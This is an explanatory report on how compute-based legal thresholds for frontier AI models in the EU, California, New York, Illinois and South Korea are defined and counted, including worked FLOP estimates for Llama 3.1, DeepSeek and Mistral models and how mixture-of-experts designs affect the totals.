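# How model architecture and training methods affect size-based legal definitions of frontier AI models

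## What the laws measure, and why they measure size

In AI policy, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Since 2023, several governments have placed special duties on the companies that build these models, such as assessing severe risks, publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers have mostly decided which models these duties cover by the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois all have a threshold of this kind in law, and a US presidential order had one before them.

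Legislators worry about what a model can do, and they use the number of training operations as a proxy because more operations have usually produced more capable models. How much ability a given number of operations produces depends on the model's design, the stages of its training, and the starting point of that training. Two models with the same count can therefore differ widely in ability, and a model with a lower count can be more capable than one with a higher count.

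### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are roughly short words or parts of words. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the model's outputs. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that score well. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests.

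Training a model involves adding and multiplying numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over a model's training is its training compute. Because every training token passes through the model, this total grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. "Size" in these laws therefore mostly means the size of the training job. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text can require as many operations as a much larger model trained on less.

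The thresholds count total operations, not operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the count to the distance a car has travelled. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the pace of a modern AI processor, would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. A hundred thousand such chips could do it in under twelve days if none of them idled. The two quantities are easy to confuse, partly because both are written as "FLOPs". Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A computer that fast would need about 100 billion of these chips, so on that reading the rule would not cover any model.

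### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest of the general thresholds. It classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if the model has "high impact capabilities", which regulators presume when the cumulative computation used for training exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Article 51(2)). The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026, but the figure is the same in the consolidated text of July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) dates the start of the rules for general-purpose models to 2 August 2025 and the start of enforcement to a year later. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

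California wrote the first American state law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding model. Under a separate revenue test, developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

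The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and revenue test. The version that the governor first signed, in December 2025, also required a compute cost above $100 million, as the Senate's earlier text shows. That version also covered smaller models that a developer trains to mimic a larger one, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version leaves them out. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

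Illinois followed in July. The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word but imposes new duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the act the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The start dates in the table below come from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

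South Korea has a compute threshold comparable to those in Europe and the United States. The decree under its AI Basic Act applies safety duties to "high-performance AI", which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes as systems with a cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP. Compute is probably not the only criterion, since the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* also lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

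President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold anywhere. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, and no federal threshold has replaced it, but the American state laws are based on it and use the same number.

| Law | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 | Source |
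|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Presumption of high impact capabilities | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Act Service Desk |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | Model is a frontier model; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
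| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California, plus yearly audits of large developers from 2028 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 | Greenberg Traurig |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, cumulative | One criterion for extra safety duties | In force since 22 January 2026; fines mostly deferred for at least a year | International Trade Administration |
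| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* |

### What follows from crossing the line

Similar thresholds have quite different legal effects. In the three American states, the threshold is a conclusive definition. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if the training went badly and the result is mediocre. No official has the power to classify a model just below the threshold as a frontier model, however capable it is.

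California's definition can be changed only by the legislature. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it, and the department collected public comments for the first round until June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General rewrite the definitions by regulation, which would have been much faster.

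In Europe the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. Article 52 of the AI Act lets a provider argue that its model, though above 10^25 FLOP, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. More importantly, the Act can also cover models below the threshold. Article 51(1) includes any general-purpose model that shows high impact capabilities on suitable tests and benchmarks, whatever its training compute. The Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

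Korea appears to use compute as one indicator among several. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft safety notice that combined the 10^26 threshold with "additional risk-based criteria". If a system must meet all of them, the Korean rule is narrower than California's, which uses the same threshold, because a model can exceed the threshold and still not be covered.

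These differences matter when a design choice lowers the count without lowering ability. California's law then no longer covers the model at all. In Europe the model loses only the presumption, and the Commission can still designate it if somebody notices it and the Commission decides to act.

### Where parameter counts appear

Most "size-based" laws do not count parameters, though some discussions give the impression that they do. Where a parameter count does appear, it is secondary.

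The AI Act refers to the number of parameters in two places that are relevant to how a model is classified. Recital 98, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, treats a model with at least a billion parameters (tiny by current standards), trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, as displaying "significant generality". That phrase comes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* quotes in full, so the figure is relevant to whether a model is general-purpose, but not to whether it carries systemic risk. Annex XIII lists the criteria for the Commission's designation decisions. As enacted in 2024, the list starts with the number of parameters, without giving a figure, followed by the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, the model's inputs and outputs, its benchmark results, and its reach among business and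 individual users.

Executive Order 14110's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required at least "tens of billions" of parameters, broad training data, and high performance at tasks that pose serious security risks. On paper, at least, coverage depended on a parameter count as well as the compute figure that triggered the reports. The state laws copied the compute figure but not the parameter minimum. SB 53 mentions parameters only to define "model weights", the stored numbers that a developer must protect from theft.

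None of these texts distinguishes between the number of parameters a model stores and the number it uses to process a given token. In older designs the two numbers were the same.

### Why compute became the proxy

The case for compute starts from an empirical regularity. When researchers train language models at many scales, the models' error on unseen text, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. The common name for such curves is scaling laws, and a simple version is a power law:

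$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. Suppose that b is 0.05, which is close to what early work on language models reported. Ten times the compute then multiplies the rest of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Doubling the compute cuts it by only 3 or 4%. Because returns are this slow, regulators think in powers of ten, and it would make little sense to argue over whether a threshold should be 1.0 or 1.2 × 10^26.

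The curve assumes that the developer uses the compute with a good balance between parameters and data. Scaling laws also describe the best balance for a given amount of compute, and a developer who strays far from it gets a worse model for the same amount. The curve's constants also depend on the training method and architecture, so improving either one shifts the whole curve.

The second gap is between a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, and its practical skills. Regulators are concerned with the skills, which follow the loss only loosely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Small versions scored near zero, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure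 would show steady progress. That may be right, but a finer measure would be of limited help to regulators, because many of the outcomes that matter are themselves all-or-nothing, such as whether a set of instructions for a weapon works. On either view, compute is a fair guide to a model's general level but doesn't reliably show which particular skills it has.

Compute is only loosely linked to a model's abilities, but the laws use it largely because developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training begins, and can calculate the approximate compute from these. The state laws make use of this. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started to train a model with the intention of using enough compute, so it knows its legal position months before it knows what the model can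 do. California has also told its Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but it is harder for outsiders to verify when a developer publishes nothing about its training.

Compute thresholds were also attractive because a training run near them costs many millions of dollars and needs specialised hardware, so they spare universities and small companies without a list of exemptions. In SB 53's findings, the legislature said it wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

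A compute threshold works only as long as it keeps pace with the technology, and two trends give reasons to move it in opposite directions. One is that developers have been spending more on training. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, so more and more models cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25, that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one.

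Meanwhile, training methods have become more efficient, which is a reason to lower the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that pace, a result that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 after two and a half years. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary. It mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons, but does not specify whether the thresholds should rise or fall.

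### A filter, not a measure of danger

Supporters of compute thresholds have mostly made modest claims for them. The same article recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and pairing it with a way to update it. On this view, the compute count selects the models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations and risk assessments then determine whether those models are dangerous.

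The European and American thresholds differ tenfold. When the EU settled on 10^25, that figure covered the strongest models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The American figure of 10^26 was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4 and higher than that of any known model at the time. It was a guess about where new and unfamiliar risks would first appear. Neither threshold was based on a finding that models become dangerous at that level of compute.

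A model can be dangerous even if its training used far less compute than a frontier model's. MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, is one example. When researchers set it to search for toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this risk by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The state laws have no equivalent, and a tool as narrow as MegaSyn would not meet their generality requirement anyway. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

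For a filter of this kind, missing a capable model is a more serious error than catching an unremarkable one. The developer of an unremarkable model above the line has to produce some reports and assessments, but a capable model below the line never gets a closer look. SB 53 does include a test of capability, which requires large frontier developers to define their own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk and then assess their models against them. But this duty applies only to companies already covered by the compute threshold, and only to their frontier models. If a developer's design or training method keeps a strong model under 10^26 operations, nothing later in the statute covers it.

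## How the compute of a training run is counted

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. That is close enough to tell a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^26, but a model near a legal threshold, such as 10^26 operations, can fall on either side of it, depending on the method and on what the developer includes in the total.

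### Estimating from the model's design

The design method needs only two facts about the training run:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses per token, and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations that one parameter requires for one token. Two of them occur in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. For each parameter, the model multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. The other four occur in the backward pass, when the training program computes how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. For each parameter, the program computes how the error depends on the parameter and how it depends on the incoming number, and passes the second result back to the previous layer. Each result takes one multiplication and one addition. *Training Compute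 Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre, uses the same breakdown. It adds that a parameter takes four operations instead of six if the developer has frozen it, because the program doesn't need to compute how to change it.

D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion.

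Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient test case. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and Meta published an unusual amount of detail about it. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is almost four times the EU threshold and well under half of the American one.

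The formula 6ND leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the tokens before it. The compute this takes per token grows with the length of the text. A detailed count for Llama 3.1 that includes attention comes to 4.06 × 10^25 operations, 6 to 7% more than the formula gives. Most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000 tokens. If attention's compute per token rises in proportion to length, these figures imply that it adds only 3 or 4% at 8,000 tokens but around 60% at 131,000. A developer that trained mainly on very long documents would undercount badly with 6ND, and Erben and colleagues advise a more detailed formula for such cases.

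The Commission's guidelines give the formula 6ND for "large" dense models. A footnote defines a model as large if it has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Every modern language model passes this test, even on the longest inputs, where attention accounts for a substantial share of the compute. Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters, while a twelfth of its maximum input length is about 11,000 tokens. The footnote was probably supposed to refer to the width of the model's layers, which is a much smaller number than the parameter count.

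### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware method ignores the model and looks at the chips:

$$C = n \times t \times p \times u$$

Here n is the number of chips, t is how long they ran, in seconds, p is one chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reached. Utilisation is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other's results. In language model training it is typically 20–60%.

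Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which have a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for this model (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Utilisation was around 40%, so the estimate is:

$$(3.084 \times 10^{7}) \times 3{,}600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

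The estimate from GPU-hours is 16% above the 6ND figure and 8% above the detailed count, which is good agreement for methods that share no inputs. But it depends heavily on the utilisation figure. At the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the same GPU-hours give 5.5 × 10^25. An outsider who knew the GPU-hours but had to guess the utilisation could defend any figure from 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25.

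Llama 3.1 is fairly typical. Across 23 models with enough public information to use both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They prefer the hardware method for regulation because it includes everything the chips did, whatever the training technique, and doesn't require a developer to reveal its model's architecture or the size of its data set. But the method can't easily separate different activities on the same chips. If a rule counts fine-tuning and excludes evaluation, for example, the developer has to keep separate records of each or use the design method.

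### What the European Commission counts

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They appear to be unchanged, since the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered only the July 2025 text in May 2026.

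The guidelines set out two ways to count compute, each for a different threshold. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, providers count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. The Commission's rough criterion for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, images or video. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, providers must use the cumulative count, which generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers pretraining, fine-tuning, generating any synthetic training data that is not public, and training any existing model whose parameters the provider incorporates.

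The Commission leaves out computation that only tests a model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It also leaves out computation that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a better training technique. This second exemption is large, since a developer may run many experiments before settling on a design. It is also sensible, because the results help every later model, often including other companies', and there is no obvious way to divide the experiments' compute among those models.

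A provider must make its first estimate before it starts the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10^25, it must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total reaches or will reach the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers commit their chips and settle the final configuration between a few days and two weeks before training starts. Since large runs usually last two to four months, the Commission should learn of a model long before it can be tested.

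Providers can use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They must document their assumptions and report the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, although a 30% margin doesn't justify that much precision.

Given the margin of error, a provider that reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it unless it has designated their model, and the guidelines have no special rule for an estimate whose margin includes the threshold. Such a provider apparently only has to keep monitoring its total.

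The average gap between the two methods is also wider than the margin. Suppose the design method gives 8.0 × 10^24 for a model and the hardware method gives 1.1 × 10^25. The provider can choose either, if it honestly thinks the result is accurate. Erben and colleagues had suggested that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, in this case 9.4 × 10^24. The Commission did not adopt this proposal, which would have removed the choice of method but still left the model in this example below the threshold.

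### California's shorter rule

SB 53's only rules for counting compute are in its two-sentence definition of a frontier model, which the California Department of Technology reproduces in its call for comments. The table compares that definition with the European rules.

| Item | European Commission guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
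| Generating synthetic data | Counted unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Training of models that the developer merges into the final one | Counted | Unclear |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Research experiments | Excluded if only people learn from them | Not mentioned |
| Training of separate reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning | Excluded | Not mentioned |
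| Recomputed activations | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Number format | All floating-point formats count equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count |
| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | None stated |

Some of the gaps are easy to fill. People don't ordinarily describe evaluating a model as part of training it, so it is safe to assume that evaluations don't count in California either. Other gaps are harder, and a developer has to decide how to fill them without knowing whether the Attorney General and the courts will agree. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their laws have the same gaps.

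### Choices that can decide a close case

**Recomputed activations.** During the forward pass, each layer of a model produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them. Recomputing all of them requires a second forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter and token and raises the total by a third, from 6ND to 8ND. A run that comes to 8.0 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula then involves about 1.07 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold.

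The Commission lets providers leave these operations out, which makes sense because they save memory and add nothing to the model's ability. SB 53 refers to the quantity of computing power used to train the model, and a literal reading would include them. In practice, whether they are counted may depend on the method, since the 6ND formula omits them, while a count based on the chips' own activity records includes them unless the developer subtracts them.

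Chips can represent a number with 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but each halving roughly doubles the speed. The Commission counts all operations equally, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits therefore reaches the threshold in about half the time on the same chips. Counting operations equally fits the evidence that Erben and colleagues cite, that a model trained in 32-bit format is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit format.

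The number format causes errors mainly in the hardware method, where the peak speed must match the format the developer used. For 10,000 H100 chips running for 25 days at 40% utilisation, the formula gives 8.5 × 10^24 operations with the 16-bit peak, which is below the EU threshold. If the chips actually ran in 8-bit format at the same utilisation, the correct total is 1.7 × 10^25, which is above it. Many developers mix formats within one run. If they cannot separate the phases, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format for the whole run, though they accept that this may overstate the total.

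More radical formats make it less clear what counts as an operation. BitNet, an experimental design, stores most parameters as single bits and replaces most of the usual multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues estimate that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model, which would reduce the count for a run the size of Llama 3.1's from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 1.0 × 10^24. But they derived this figure from the energy that the simpler operations save, not from the number of operations. If every operation counts equally, as the Commission wants, the reduction should be far smaller. California's wording is safer here because it explicitly covers integer arithmetic, whereas the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations.

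**Discarded work.** When a training run goes wrong, developers return to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue from there, discarding the work done since. Hardware failures account for little of this loss. During Llama 3's training, chips failed about every three hours, which reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%. Abandoning a long stretch of training because the model has stopped improving wastes more compute. If the stretches that led to the final model used 9.0 × 10^24 operations and the abandoned ones used 1.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, and the model exceeds a 10^25 threshold only if the abandoned part counts.

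Erben and colleagues would count only the run that produced the final model. The Commission's general rule also seems to exclude abandoned stretches of training, because they contributed nothing to the model's capabilities, although the guidelines list only research and failed experiments as examples. An exception is synthetic data, where a provider must count the compute used to generate samples that it then rejects. In California, the phrase "original training run" could either include or exclude abandoned stretches.

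**Merged models.** Developers sometimes combine several trained models into one by averaging their parameters. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6.0 × 10^24 operations, makes two copies, trains each on different material with another 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and averages the results. Each copy took 8.5 × 10^24 operations, including the base training. The merged model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 if the shared base counts once, or 1.7 × 10^25 if it counts twice, though there is no obvious reason to count it twice.

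The Commission requires providers to include the compute used to produce all the combined parameters, so the merged model is above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues reach the same total, but they note that merging usually adds much less ability than the extra compute would suggest. When a developer instead uses several finished models as the starting parts of one larger model, they recommend counting only the part that took the most compute to train. A larger model built from ten models of 10^25 operations each would then count as 10^25 operations, rather than 10^26 under the Commission's rule. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

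Most of these choices change the total by 15 to 100%, which is small compared with the tenfold steps in which regulators set thresholds. They matter for a developer that plans a run of 8 or 9 × 10^25 operations and wants to know whether California's law applies, but not for a model at 10^24 or 10^27. It is safest for such a developer to assume the higher count.

### Checking a declared figure from outside

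Developers supply the compute figures themselves, and a low figure can spare them a lot of work. Erben and colleagues examine how the EU could check these figures. The Joint Research Centre published the study but did not adopt its views.

The simplest check is to ask for both estimates and the numbers behind them. The Commission can already do this, because the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy consumption, and lets the Commission request further information. The Commission can also make a third estimate from energy use. Dividing the electricity a run consumed by the power each chip draws gives a rough number of chip-hours, which can be put into the hardware formula.

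Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times between the estimates as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so a much stricter test would produce false accusations. The check can therefore expose a gross understatement but is nearly useless near the threshold. For example, a provider could declare 7 × 10^24 for a run of 1.2 × 10^25 and still be within that factor of two. The check also fails if a provider falsifies all its inputs consistently. The regulator, or someone it trusts, would need access to the hardware to catch that.

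Cloud companies could supply independent evidence of the compute used in a training run. Many developers rent their chips, and the cloud companies keep billing records of how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. From these records a regulator could calculate an upper limit on the size of a run, though often a loose one, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. A developer can also divide a run among several cloud companies, and the evidence is less reliable when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. The legal obstacles are just as serious. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand these records. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme, in which developers ask their cloud company for the data as proof of compliance.

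Regulators could also compare a model's test results with its declared compute and investigate any model that does much better than expected. This would probably catch some false declarations. But a model with better training data or a more efficient design would also do better than expected, so regulators would often investigate companies that had done nothing wrong. The method would still be useful in Europe, where the Commission can designate a capable model regardless of its compute. Under the American state laws, a strong result would prove nothing unless someone could also show that the declared compute was wrong.

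A developer might also fail to declare a run at all. To address this, Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that regulators keep a register of large computing clusters and protect whistleblowers. Before its repeal, Executive Order 14110 similarly required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size takes about seven hours to perform 10^24 operations, three days to reach the EU threshold and a month to reach the American one.

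## Mixture-of-experts models: active and total parameters

A mixture-of-experts model stores many more parameters than it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, stores 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Using the larger number in the formula 6ND overstates the model's training compute by a factor of 18, which wrongly puts it above the EU threshold.

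### How the router saves work

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, after the attention step, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with several parallel ones, called experts. It also adds a router, a small component that picks a few experts for each token.

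Mixtral 8x7B, an early mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its size as 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. The six unused experts therefore account for 34 billion parameters, or about 5.7 billion each across all layers. That leaves fewer than 2 billion for attention and the other parts that process every token.

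DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts to choose from in most of its layers, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The router scores each of the 256 by comparing the token's current representation, u, with a vector that it has learned for that expert. It keeps the eight with the highest scores and rescales those scores to add up to one. The layer's output is:

$$h = u + F_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 8}} g_i\,F_i(u)$$

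Each F is an expert's network, and g is that expert's rescaled score. The other 248 experts require no computation for this token in the forward or backward pass.

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 11.3 billion parameters across the 257 experts in one mixture-of-experts layer. Each token uses nine of those experts, or about 0.4 billion parameters. Doubling the number of experts would add about 11 billion stored parameters to the layer but almost no computation per token if each token still used nine, since the router has only 1.8 million parameters.

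If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the other experts learn little and the chips holding the busy ones delay the rest. DeepSeek corrects such imbalances after every training step by lowering the router's scores for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones.

### The count for DeepSeek-V3

Idle experts do no work, so N in the formula 6ND is the number of active parameters. This is the standard count in research on these models, for example in Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, so:

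$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is a third of the EU threshold. With 671 billion parameters instead of 37 billion, the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

The hardware figures rule out the larger number. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Even if every chip had run at that speed the whole time, the total would have been only 2.0 × 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, it would have been 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. This estimate is more than twice the figure from the model's design, probably because DeepSeek's real utilisation was lower.

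The European Commission's guidelines correctly count only active parameters when estimating the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model, but this is easy to miss because they define the parameter count in 6ND as the total number of parameters. They offer that formula only for some dense models. For other models, the estimate is the number of training passes times the operations in each pass, which for a mixture of experts includes only operations that use active parameters. Erben and colleagues say explicitly that only active parameters should count, and that the hardware method needs no adjustment because the chips never perform the skipped operations. California's wording also leads to counting only active parameters.

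### Open-weight models from 2026

DeepSeek V4 comes in two sizes, both open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters. According to DeepSeek's model card, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active, and V4-Flash has 285 billion total and 13 billion active. The technical summary *DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports 33 trillion tokens of training data for the larger model, and NVIDIA reports more than 32 trillion for the family. The table uses 32 trillion for V4-Flash and includes the dense Llama 3.1 405B for comparison.

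| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP from active parameters | FLOP if total parameters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 285 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
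| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

V4-Pro's count is 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25, but it leaves out attention and all post-training. Attention alone added 6 to 7% to the count for Llama 3.1, so V4-Pro's cumulative total is probably above the EU threshold. It is still far below the American threshold, whereas the mistaken count is about three times that threshold.

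Mistral Large 4 also has 49 billion active parameters, out of one trillion. Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Each chip has a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format and twice that in 8-bit. At the usual range of utilisation, that gives a training compute of between 1.0 × 10^25 and 6.2 × 10^25 operations. The bottom of the range corresponds to about 35 trillion tokens, close to DeepSeek's figure, and the top to more than 200 trillion, which is hard to believe. The true figure is therefore probably not far above the EU threshold. Mistral then trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights in October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*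 (Stanciuc, 2026), and that training also counts towards the threshold.

### Why neither parameter count tracks ability

A sparse model usually performs like a dense model whose size is between the sparse model's active and total parameter counts. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group, cites DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. The study concludes that neither count alone is a reliable guide to performance.

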